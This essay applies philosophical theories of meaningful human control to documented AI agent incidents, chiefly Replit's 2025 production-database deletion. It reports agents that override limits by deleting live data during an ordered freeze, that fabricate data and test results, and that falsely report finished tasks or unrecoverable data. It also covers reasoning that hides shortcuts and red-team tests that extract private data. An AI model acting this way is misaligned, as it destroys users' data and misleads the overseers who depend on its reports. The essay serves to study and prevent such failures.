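# Who Had Meaningful Control When AI Agents Went Wrong: Documented Incidents from 2025 and 2026

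## Tracking, tracing and the people behind an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a command line or online accounts, to take a series of actions towards a goal a person has set. In 2025 and 2026, agents with real accounts and permissions deleted production databases (the live records that a company's customers depend on), bought things nobody had ordered, and harmed people who had never used them. Somebody switched on each of these agents and gave it its permissions, but it is harder to say whether anybody had enough control over it to be responsible for what it did.

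The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report on British weapon systems by the campaign group Article 36. It won wide support among diplomats at the United Nations, although nobody had defined it exactly. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed a theory of it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, with two conditions called tracking and tracing. Roughly, a system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the right human reasons, and it meets the tracing condition if some person behind it understands enough to bear responsibility for it. They wrote mainly about drones and self-driving cars but meant the theory to cover autonomous systems in general. Applying it to an AI agent requires knowing how a person's request leads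 to effects in the world.

### From a request to an action

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it turns that text into actions, and engineers now call this software the harness. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines it as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools, keeps its place in a task and produces effects outside itself. The harness gives the model the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model produces text that names a tool and how to use it, such as a command to run or a page to open. The harness carries out the step and returns the result, and the model proposes another. This repeats until the task is finished or the agent stops to ask the user something. With a chatbot, a person decides whether to act on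 the text. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent performs the action it would otherwise only describe, so a small misunderstanding can end in something irreversible.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, identifies the vendor and amount, assigns a category and files the claim in the employer's expense system. The system then flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent has no information about the cap, so it pauses and asks whether to fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive before trying again. Anthropic counts four components behind such behaviour: the model; the instructions and guardrails around it, which are all that Anthropic means by "harness"; the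 tools, without which Claude could read a receipt but not file it; and the environment, meaning the files, websites and systems the agent can reach.

Instructions and permissions are easy to confuse. An instruction such as "never submit expenses without the user's confirmation" is text that the model processes, and it works only to the extent that the model follows it. A permission is a property of the software or the account. In Anthropic's own apps, users can set an action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so an agent may read a calendar freely but need approval to send an invitation. The pause for approval is called a confirmation step. Other permissions take the form of a token, a stored digital key that lets a program act on an account without a password. If an agent holds a token that allows deletion, and nothing else blocks the command, the agent can delete even if its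 instructions forbid it. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction between alignment, which shapes how the model responds to reasons, and containment, which limits what the agent can do regardless of how the model is disposed.

### The chain behind one action

At least five parties may be involved when an AI agent files a single expense claim. A developer trained the model. Another company may have built the agent product around it and chosen its default instructions and confirmation steps. An infrastructure provider hosts the data and issues the tokens. The employer deployed the agent and connected it to the expense system, and the employee typed the request.

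One company can fill several places in the chain. OpenAI, for instance, trains the model in ChatGPT Agent and builds the software around it. Most makers of agents cannot do this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and found that nearly all relied on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. One of its case studies is Breeze, which customers of the business-software company HubSpot use to assemble agents from templates. HubSpot cannot foresee every use a customer will make of such an agent, and the customer cannot inspect the behaviour of the underlying model, which comes from OpenAI. Staufer and colleagues describe the result as a joint product that neither side fully controls or sees into.

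Published documents provide little of the missing information. Staufer and colleagues found no disclosed results of internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and only four agents had a safety report that covered the agent itself and not just the model inside it. They relied on public documents and some correspondence with the companies, so a large customer may well know more than the survey shows, though a small one probably does not.

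The parties behind an AI agent each lack different information. Users know best what they will use a system for, and so how its failure would harm them, but *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that they may not know about limitations discovered earlier in the chain. Deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, yet they adapt the model to the settings where harm occurs. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act divides duties among model providers, system providers and deployers. It also warns that some software companies have shifted responsibility for managing risk onto end users who had little practical control over it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists two further parties, the operator of the server through which an agent reaches a tool and the employee who reviews the agent's work.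 As more parties join the chain, it becomes easier for each to assume that another has checked.

### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from the philosophy of free will. Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible for their actions, even though those actions are caused by brains, upbringing and circumstance, as long as they had the right kind of control. This view suits a theory about machines because it allows that people can remain responsible for a decision after delegating it to a device.

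They adopt the notion of "guidance control". According to Fischer and Ravizza's *Moral Responsibility for Actions* (2012), a chapter of a book first printed in 1998, the core idea is that a person has guidance control of an action if it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and is the person's own. A mechanism here is whatever process leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation.

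A mechanism responds to reasons if strong reasons to act otherwise would lead to a different action in a broad enough range of circumstances. For example, someone with agoraphobia sees a person in the street who needs help. They accept that they ought to go out, and they could do so without serious risk, but the phobia keeps them indoors. We excuse them because recognizing the reason does not change what they do. The test depends on how the actual process is disposed to work, not on whether the person could have brought about the other circumstances.

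People make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. This requires them to believe, on proper evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may react to them morally because of those effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that the coin is random and cannot blame it afterwards. Victims of brainwashing fail this requirement because the reasons behind their behaviour are somebody else's, even though their behaviour may respond to those reasons very well.

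Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend guidance control from persons to machines by counting a device as part of the mechanism through which people act. A drone, its operators and their screens then form one decision-making system, and we can ask whether that system responds to reasons and whether anyone has made it their own. Philosophers have produced counterexamples to guidance control as a complete theory of responsibility. Most of these don't undermine its use here, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take no side in the general dispute and use the theory as a pattern for what control over a machine should look like.

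### Tracking

"Responding to reasons" is still vague, and to sharpen it they turn to Robert Nozick, who had used a similar idea to define knowledge. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Explanations* sets out his theory, a person S knows that p if and only if:

1. p is true;
2. S believes that p;
3. if p were not true, S would not believe that p;
4. if p were true, S would believe that p.

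The last two are subjunctive conditionals, which concern what would happen if things were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone watching a Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal. While the viewer is in the kitchen getting coffee, rain stops play and the BBC shows last year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. The viewer comes back, sees Federer serving for the match, switches off and concludes that Federer is this year's champion. Play later resumes and Federer does win. The viewer's belief is true and based on good grounds, but condition 3 fails because the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

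A record of good results doesn't prove tracking, because machines too can be right for the wrong reasons. One image classifier learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies very well, but it relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires a system to respond, "demonstrably and verifiably", to the human moral reasons relevant in the situation, however many devices and layers of software separate a person from the final effect. A system that meets the condition would have acted differently if the relevant people had had different reasons. It would also have detected any morally relevant difference in the facts, and changed its behaviour where those reasons called for it. In the paper's military example, the relevant fact is whether children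 are present at a target. A commander's resolve to spare children will not protect them if the system would report an empty site whether or not they were there.

Suppose a user tells an AI agent to delete only test data. The instruction might have no effect on what the agent does, or the agent might follow it but rely on a false record of which data are test data. Tracking fails in both cases, but the remedies have little in common.

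Language models are probabilistic, so the same request can lead to different actions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that a probabilistic system can still meet the tracking condition. They leave it to people to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose, with a higher one in health care than in a shop.

"Moral reason" is also a broader term than it sounds. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, notes that writers in this field use it as a placeholder for goals, plans, norms, intentions and values, so an instruction to leave some code alone counts. Kozlovski objects to the tracking condition because reasons, even after careful weighing, do not always favour one course of action over the others, and it is then unclear what a system that tracked them perfectly would do. This difficulty is real for choices such as hiring, but less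 pressing where every reason anyone had was a reason against what the agent did.

### Tracing

A driver who is too drunk to control a car causes a serious accident. At the moment of the crash, the driver lacks the capacities that responsibility requires. But the driver is still responsible because, while sober, they chose to drink knowing that they would drive. If someone had secretly drugged the driver's tea, there would be no such choice to trace responsibility back to.

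The drunk-driver case involves one person at two times, but responsibility for what a machine does can involve many people. Modern airliners have systems that steer the plane away from a collision in a split second, and pilots normally defer to these systems. Pilots ought to check beforehand whether the system will let them do what they ought to do, and they are responsible for the outcome if they skip a check they could have made. But pilots also rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of these people failed in their task and the pilot was not at fault, responsibility may trace back to the person who failed. On this view, designers owe it to users to build systems that users can check without undue difficulty.

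The tracing condition generalises this. Among the people who design, program, operate or deploy the system there must be at least one human being who

- understands, or is in a position to understand, the capabilities of the system and the possible effects of its use; and
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of how the system affects the world and the role they occupy.

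The same person has to meet both parts. It is not enough for programmers to know a weapon's limits and for commanders to know that they will answer for its use. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) at one point refers more loosely to the same "(group of) persons", which might let a company pass when the knowledge is scattered among its staff. The stricter wording is better, because what an engineer knows does not restrain a manager who has never heard it.

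The phrase "in a position to understand" widens the condition to include people who could have found out but did not bother. How much they must understand is less clear. Kozlovski asks whether knowing how a system typically behaves is enough or whether expert knowledge of its inner logic is needed, and reports that the framework is deliberately vague on this so that it can fit different fields. For an AI agent, a sensible minimum seems to be knowing which accounts it can reach, what its tokens allow, and which of its limits are only instructions.

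In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, with a safety driver on board. Kozlovski argues that simply designating that driver, or a software engineer, as the responsible party would not achieve tracing, because the person needs training for the role and technology that lets them carry it out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise want tracing to ensure that somebody along the chain is able and motivated to prevent the harm, not just to identify a culprit. Where nobody qualifies, there may be a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person meets the conditions of moral responsibility.

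### Presence, authority and wrongdoing

Keeping a human "in the loop" is not enough for control. A person may be able to affect part of a process but have no influence over the parts that matter morally, or too little information to use the influence they have. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention the operator who pushes a button by reflex when a light goes on. Approving an AI agent's actions can become similarly automatic. Anthropic says that users sometimes tune out repeated requests for approval when a task takes dozens of actions, so its programming agent, Claude Code, has a mode that shows the user the whole plan for approval at the start. Baum and colleagues argue that overseeing every step also defeats the purpose of an agent, since one that handles dozens of messages an hour is worth having only if nobody must approve them one by one.

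The tracking condition requires only that the reasons be human, so they may belong to a designer, a programmer or a lawmaker rather than the user. A self-driving car should obey the traffic rules even if its passenger is in a hurry. An agent that refuses to file a hotel bill above the employer's cap frustrates the employee but tracks the employer's reasons. A user's satisfaction or frustration with an agent therefore does not by itself show whether it was under control. The sources of an AI agent's behaviour are also hard to separate. Shapira and colleagues point out that the model's provider shapes an agent through training and system-level constraints, while its owner shapes it through instruction files, tool permissions and settings.

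Deciding whose reasons are relevant is a moral judgement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that people who accept the tracking condition can still disagree about whether a given system meets it. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) proposes limiting the choice to normative reasons, which are those that actually count for or against an action, whether or not they motivate anyone.

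A system can also be under meaningful control and do wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a commander who knows that an autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. In their view, both conditions hold, because the weapon responds to the commander's bad reasons and the commander knows what it can and cannot do. The attack is deliberate and unlawful, and the commander is clearly responsible. The example fits the definition a little awkwardly, since one could object that the *relevant* moral reasons were the ones the weapon could not respond to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the deployer's reasons as the relevant ones here, but someone who started from the victims' reasons would conclude that the tracking condition failed. A claim that an agent was "under control" therefore means little unless the person making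 it specifies whose reasons count.

### Proximal and distal reasons

A single person usually has several reasons for the same action. A driver may steer right to leave the motorway, to get home, to go to bed early, and to be fresh for work the next day. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange such reasons on a scale according to how closely they bear on the system's behaviour. A proximal reason, such as the intention to steer right or, for a coding agent, the instruction "do not change the code now", is closely tied to a single action. A distal reason, such as the aim to get home safely or to "keep the business running", is broader, lasts longer, and explains many actions. Social norms and laws are usually more distal still. The scale ranks reasons relative to one another, not by time, so a steering command from Earth is still proximal even if a vehicle on Mars executes it some 14 minutes later.

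Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to a fatal crash in 2016. A Tesla Model S was driving on "Autopilot", a mode that required the driver to stay alert and ready to take over. Its sensors failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road, and the car hit the lorry, killing the driver. Tesla argued that the car had performed within its known limits and that the driver had ignored repeated warnings to take the wheel. Judged by proximal reasons alone, the car did well, because it would have stopped if the driver had braked in time. But the driver also wanted to arrive safely, and the car failed to respond to that reason in two ways. It did not detect the lorry, and it had no way to detect that the driver was not going to step in, so it did not slow down and pull into the emergency lane after its warnings went unanswered. Tracing was also doubtful, since the driver may not have been properly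 trained to use a half-automated car, and the name "Autopilot" may have encouraged him to overestimate what it could do.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sketch a policy with two rules. The system responds to a proximal reason if and only if it does not conflict with a more distal one, and among the reasons that pass this test it responds to the most proximal. In their example, Lucy steers by hand through thick fog towards a wreck she has not seen, and her car swerves around it because her plan to get home safely overrides her steering. John wants to drive past the same accident, but his car pulls over because the legal duty to help is more distal than any of his plans. They do not insist on this ordering, which puts safety ahead of the driver's freedom. Many people would not want John's car, and other orderings would put freedom first. They argue more generally that more automation can bring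 more meaningful control if it makes the system more responsive to the reasons that matter, and that an extra human intervention may add none.

Baum and colleagues apply the distinction to AI agents with an invented example, a "secretary agent" that manages correspondence for the head of a research group. The agent declines meetings, and each refusal is easy to defend because the slot is taken or the topic is marginal. Over a week, though, the refusals fall mostly on students who want supervision, because their requests tend to come at short notice. The head of the group cares a great deal about mentoring. The agent has missed that distal reason, but someone reviewing the refusals one at a time would have approved them all.

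A human secretary would learn about the mentoring from colleagues or in conversation, and could explain what mattered and why. Baum and colleagues argue that no such channel is reliable with an AI agent, so people who delegate to one have to write down beforehand their broader commitments, the limits of its authority and the circumstances in which it must hand a decision back. They accept that nobody can write down everything and propose that people revise the document as they inspect what the agent has done. This can work when the mistake is a week of declined meetings, but it helps little when the first mistake destroys something permanently.

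For any given incident, the two conditions come down to five questions:

1. Which reasons did the agent's behaviour respond to, and whose were they?
2. Which relevant reasons, or facts, did it miss?
3. Who understood, or could have understood, what the agent had the power to do?
4. Who knew, or could have known, that others would hold them to account for it?
5. Was that the same person?

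## What incident reports can prove about an agent's reasons

Baum and colleagues note that tracking is a counterfactual relation, so it depends on what an agent would have done in other circumstances. An incident report describes only one run. We may learn from it that an agent deleted a database after its user told it to change nothing, but not what the agent would have done without that instruction, or what it does in other runs when users give the same instruction.

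### One run and many

To learn whether the instruction "do not change the code now" has any effect on a coding agent, a team would have to run the same task many times with the instruction and many times without it. If the agent changed the code in 5% of the runs with the instruction and 60% of the runs without it, the instruction would have a large effect, though the agent would still sometimes violate it. If the rate were 5% either way, the instruction would have no effect. A report of a single violation is consistent with both results, so it can't show whether the instruction had any effect.

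A single incident is also consistent with almost any failure rate. People write incident reports when something goes wrong, so the reported runs aren't a random sample. An agent that fails once in a million runs will produce about one incident if people run it a million times. One failure therefore refutes the claim that an agent always responds to a certain reason, but it doesn't show whether the agent falls below the reliability threshold people have set for the task.

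A clean record also proves less than it seems to. Suppose an agent obeys an instruction in 60 independent trials. If its true violation rate is p, the chance of 60 clean trials is (1 − p)^60, which falls to 5% when p is about 4.9%. By the usual 95% standard, the trials cannot rule out a violation rate of nearly one in twenty. The statistical "rule of three" approximates this upper limit as 3/n after n trials without a failure. Getting the limit down to 1% therefore takes about 300 clean trials, and getting it down to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

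A user who has run an agent once a day for two months without trouble has about 60 trials, which are probably not independent. Sixty commands within one conversation provide far less evidence, because a single misunderstanding can affect all of them.

### Where the reports come from

Many public incidents begin with a post by the person who suffered the loss. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, wrote on X that a coding agent made by Replit had deleted his production database. Victims are good witnesses to what they asked for and what they lost, but they see a chat window, not the permissions and tokens behind it. They may also be guessing at first. One of Lemkin's early posts, for example, began "If @Replit deleted my database".

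The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) relied on these posts and on screenshots of what appeared to be the agent's messages. The Register asked Replit for comment but had received no reply by publication. The AI Incident Database reprints that article. The OECD's AI incident monitor has an entry on the case, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, which consists mostly of an AI-generated summary and classification. The entry refers to "permanent data loss", although The Register had reported that Lemkin restored the database after the agent wrongly told him this was impossible. All three accounts go back to Lemkin, so they are not independent sources.

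Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that incident databases depend on voluntary reports and public information, so they usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning or its browser history.

Companies have that material, and their statements can reveal causes that no outsider could have found. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues cite the company's explanation that someone had changed the chatbot's standing instructions to direct its response on a political topic. But a company may have an interest in blaming the user, and sometimes it doesn't know the cause. After an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI could only suggest that several changes, each seemingly beneficial, had combined badly.

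The best evidence of what an agent did is a log, made at the time, of every command and result in order. Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to keep such logs, along with documentation of the system and information about its tools, and to give them to investigators on request. These records would often show whether an agent went against an instruction it had received or acted on a false result from a tool. With a complete log, an investigator could also restart the agent from the moment before the deletion, change one reason, and repeat the run a few hundred times. That would test tracking directly, if the same model was still available and somebody could rebuild the environment it ran in.

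### Confessions

After the deletion, Lemkin shared messages in which Replit's agent described "a catastrophic error of judgement" and a violation of his explicit instructions. The agent that deleted the software company PocketOS's production database in April 2026 also produced a confession. Lemkin had asked for some of what Replit's agent wrote, though both agents' accounts read like testimony from the only witness. The agent rated the severity of its actions on a 100-point scale at his request, and according to Goedecke's *Do not yell at the language model*, he also had it write an apology to Replit's support staff.

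A language model generates a confession in the same way as any other text, from the material in its context, which by then includes the user's accusation. The context may also include the earlier commands, so a confession can be right about what happened, and anyone with the log can check. A model that is asked why it happened will usually give a cause, but a log of commands doesn't record causes, so it can't confirm that part of the confession.

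The AI Weirdness post *chatgpt will apologize for anything* shows that ChatGPT can give specific reasons for a decision it never made. The blogger opened new chats, with no history, and asked it to apologise for advice it had never given. It apologised for recommending a giraffe as chief executive and explained that it had put too much weight on "superficial traits". It gave a more plausible explanation when accused of having advised someone to plant radishes too late, saying that it had used generic timing better suited to crops such as tomatoes.

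Under Nozick's third condition for knowledge, a confession is evidence only if the model would not have confessed had it done nothing wrong. These were only a few chats, and the model had no transcript to consult. An agent that can see its own commands may well get the facts right more often, but the detail in its explanation still isn't evidence that the explanation is true.

Models seem to admit fault when a user demands an apology but justify the mistake when a user asks for an explanation. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) asked three older models to explain 20 wrong actions by another agent. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified 16 of the 20, and Gemini justified 19, typically by describing the mistake as caution about costs or as following a forecast. The samples are too small to rank the models (the 95% interval for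 16 out of 20 runs from 58% to 92%), but all three justified most of the mistakes.

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites a 1977 finding by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson that healthy people also explain their preferences with plausible reasons that did not influence them. We still ask people why they did things, partly because understanding a mistake may lead them to act differently next time, but ChatGPT's promise to give better advice about radishes had no effect on its next conversation.

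### Reasoning written before the action

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the harness may save it. This reasoning is better evidence than a confession because it comes before the action and so could have influenced it. Researchers call it "faithful" if it reflects what caused the result.

A common test of whether a model's reasoning is faithful adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. When the model switches to the hinted answer, researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 found faithfulness as low as 25% for some types of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared the reasoning with the answer that users see. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, acknowledged the hint in 93%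 of its reasoning traces and in none of its answers. For two other models the figures were about 98% and 3–5%. These figures are approximate because they come from keyword counts, but the gap is very large. An agent's confession is also written for the user, so it may leave out influences that appear in the agent's reasoning.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. *Project Ariadne* (2026) avoids this problem by altering the reasoning itself. In one case, it forced an agent to accept a premise denying human-caused climate change. The agent's final answer was almost identical to the original, so the written argument did not produce that answer.

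Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model's mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. In a comparable run where the process that set the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The run was small and not part of any production model, and Google cites it to explain why it does not penalise what its models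 write in their reasoning. However, somebody reading an agent's log after an accident is unlikely to know whether the agent's model was trained in a similar way.

The most encouraging results come from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models simple yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient with certain characteristics had heart disease, and had each model explain its answer. Other models then predicted what the first would answer about a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

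(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An observer who went from 70% to 80% would score one third. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones, so the models seem to have some self-knowledge.

This comes close to testing tracking, because it examines what a model would do if the facts were different. But 5–15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved. Mayne and colleagues tested single answers to short questions, and the models were not responding to accusations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical about self-explanations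 in general, partly because asking for one may change the decision it is meant to explain.

If an agent writes in its reasoning that the user has forbidden changes, and then makes one anyway, the instruction clearly reached the model and failed to stop it. The absence of any mention of the instruction is very weak evidence that it didn't reach the model.

### A live test and a collection

Researchers can also run agents themselves and watch what happens. Shapira and colleagues ran six agents on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, and gave them email accounts, a chat server and a largely unrestricted command line on isolated virtual machines. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break the agents. The paper presents eleven case studies and some failed attacks.

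In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when it had not, so anyone relying on its report would have recorded a success. A researcher who did not own the agent Ash asked it to keep a fictional password secret, and then to delete the email that mentioned the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it suggested resetting its whole email setup. After the researcher approved twice, Ash did the reset, which cut off its own access to the mailbox. It reported that the secret was gone, but its owner checked the mailbox on the provider's website and found the email still there. Another agent, Jarvis, listed six emails when someone asked for everything from the past 12 hours, and 18 when asked to double-check.

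Live tests also let researchers vary the circumstances. Jarvis refused a stranger's direct request for a social security number in an email, but when asked to forward the whole email, it disclosed the number unredacted, along with bank and medical details. The owner's reason for privacy was the same both times, so the wording of the request seems to have made the difference. This is only one pair of requests, but it is better evidence about tracking than most incident reports can offer.

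One example is enough to prove that a weakness exists, but these examples don't give a failure rate, and Shapira and colleagues say they did not aim for one. The participants were looking for failures, the paper does not count their attempts, and parts of the software were faulty.

The largest collection of real cases is *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), from the security company Cyera. Halamish and Tokarev gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026. The records came from the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor, safety research, the security press and online forums, so the collection doesn't independently confirm those sources. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases of damage relevant to businesses, 188 of them without an outside attacker. The largest category they listed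 separately was deletion of data or code, with 65 cases.

The totals are questionable. Halamish and Tokarev first describe the 188 as cases of direct harm without an attacker and later as cases that involved companies' production environments, and their three main categories add up to 218. Some entries involve systems that are only loosely agents, such as a customer-service chatbot whose records were exposed in a public database. Cyera also sells data-loss prevention and a product called Agent Guardian, so it benefits if the numbers alarm companies. The collection is still a useful guide to the kinds of damage that occur.

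Incident reports cannot show how often such incidents occur. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. More use could produce more incidents even if agents were becoming more reliable. They also believe that companies leave many incidents unreported, and they give no count of total agent runs, so the failure rate is unknown. Sixty-five deletions in ten thousand runs would be a far worse record than sixty-five in a billion.

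## Ignored instructions and mistaken facts: two database deletions

Tracking can fail because an agent ignores a person's reasons or because it has the facts wrong. Replit's coding agent seems to have ignored its user's reasons in July 2025, when it deleted a database during a freeze the user had ordered. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 emptied a live database that it seems to have mistaken for a spare copy. A more emphatic order won't correct an agent's false information, and an agent that disregards orders will still do so when it is better informed.

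### Lemkin's trial of Replit

Replit lets people build software by describing it to an AI agent, a practice known as "vibe coding". According to The Register, the company advertised itself as the safest place to do this, and its promotions featured an operations manager with no coding skills whose software had saved his company $145,000. Lemkin, who does not code either, used Replit to build an app for SaaStr. The agent ran on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, as The Stack reported. Rebholz (2025), in *Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue*, pieced together much of the sequence from Lemkin's posts on X, and news reports fill in the rest:

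- 10–12 July 2025: Lemkin had a prototype within hours. After that, he spent about 80% of his time looking for bugs.
- 13 July: The app stopped working. The agent added invented people to its database and overwrote the database without asking him.
- 14–15 July: The agent made up more data. Lemkin feared that it would keep overwriting his code, so he began to isolate each day's changes.
- 16 July: The agent admitted to faking test results and to being "lazy and deceptive". Lemkin still called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood. In three and a half days he had run up $607.70 in charges on top of his $25 monthly plan.
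- 17 July: Lemkin complained that the agent had spent the day covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports.
- 18 July: He found the production database empty and posted that the agent had deleted it during a freeze on changes. The agent told him that it had destroyed every version of the database, and that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, could not recover the data. The rollback worked.
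- 20 July: Lemkin wrote that apps like Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. Seconds later, the agent broke a new one. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded publicly to the deletion.
- 22 July: Replit had released its first fixes, and Lemkin was still a customer.

The Register dates several of the posts a day later than other accounts, perhaps because of time zones, so individual dates may be off by a day. SaaStr later said the lost records covered 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

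Masad wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable" and should never have been possible. He announced that Replit had begun to separate development databases from production databases automatically, and was working on staging environments and a mode in which users could plan with the agent without risking their code. NDTV reported that he also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes the same post, in which Masad said he had contacted Lemkin on the morning of Friday, 18 July.

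### Three sources of unequal value

News reports often ran together what Lemkin saw, what Masad confirmed and what the agent wrote about itself. The main claims have quite different support:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The agent deleted live data | Lemkin reported it and Masad confirmed it |
| Lemkin had ordered a freeze | Lemkin reported it, and the agent's messages agree. Masad acknowledged complaints about freezes but did not describe Lemkin's instructions |
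| The data were recoverable | Lemkin recovered them, and Masad confirmed that Replit had backups |
| The agent lacked access to Replit's internal documentation | Masad stated it |
| The agent "panicked" when its queries returned nothing | Only the agent's messages. SaaStr later repeated the claim |

Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events, as The Stack points out, so outsiders cannot check the wording of the freeze. It seems to have covered deleting database records, although someone could argue that a code freeze normally stops only changes to the program. Fortune describes a "code and action freeze", and the agent admitted in its messages that it had proceeded without the human approval its instructions required.

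The most repeated detail of the case is that Lemkin warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. SaaStr connects these warnings with the freeze, but in The Register's report, Lemkin mentions them in a video about the agent's other errors, including creating a database of 4,000 fictional people. At least some of the warnings may therefore have been about invented data.

Lemkin thought the agent's attempt to cover up the deletion was worse than the deletion, according to SFist (2025). However, the fake data, reports and test results in his dated posts came before the deletion, so the agent can't have produced them to hide it. The false statement about recovery did come afterwards. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports Masad's explanation that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". The agent's message also said that Lemkin's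 whole database was gone, so it is hard to see it as a cover-up.

The earlier fabrications still bear on control. Gizmodo reports that the agent built a fake parallel algorithm so that the app would seem to work. A test that passes because someone typed in the expected answer satisfies a proximal reason, getting the test to pass, but defeats the distal reason for having tests. The fabrications also deprived Lemkin of information he needed to supervise the agent, because he could not read the code and depended on tests and the agent's reports.

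### Why the freeze did not hold

Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction, and no software checked the agent's commands against it before they reached the database. The agent's connection to the database still accepted deletions, and would have done so however emphatically Lemkin worded the instruction. According to SaaStr's account, it was impossible to enforce a true freeze within Replit's architecture.

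It is harder to establish why the model produced a destructive command despite the instruction. This may have been partly because Replit had no discussion-only mode, so when Lemkin asked a question during the freeze, the software could respond by changing the app. The violation on 20 July came during what he called their first talk of the day. Two violations in about three days suggest that the instruction was unreliable in his project, though not that it had no effect.

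Warnings built into software have the same weakness when an agent receives them. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, written for the database tool company Prisma, Madden (2026) explains that when a database tool blocks a destructive command, its error message often names the option that overrides the block. An agent trying to finish its task tends to add that option and run the command again. In one case he cites, an agent deleted 87 tables while handling a request about a single field. A settings file had pointed the agent at the production database, and the tool did not check which database it was using. The deletion involved both an overridden warning and a false assumption about where the command would take effect.

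Lemkin had only an instruction to restrain the agent, but Replit later restricted the agent's permissions. Every app now has separate development and production databases, and Replit's current documentation states that the agent cannot modify the production one. Programs find their database through a stored address called DATABASE_URL, which points to the development database in the agent's sessions and to the production database in the published app. If the agent needs to look at production data, it uses a read-only copy. If a model ignored a freeze today and issued the same deletion, it would normally destroy only the development data.

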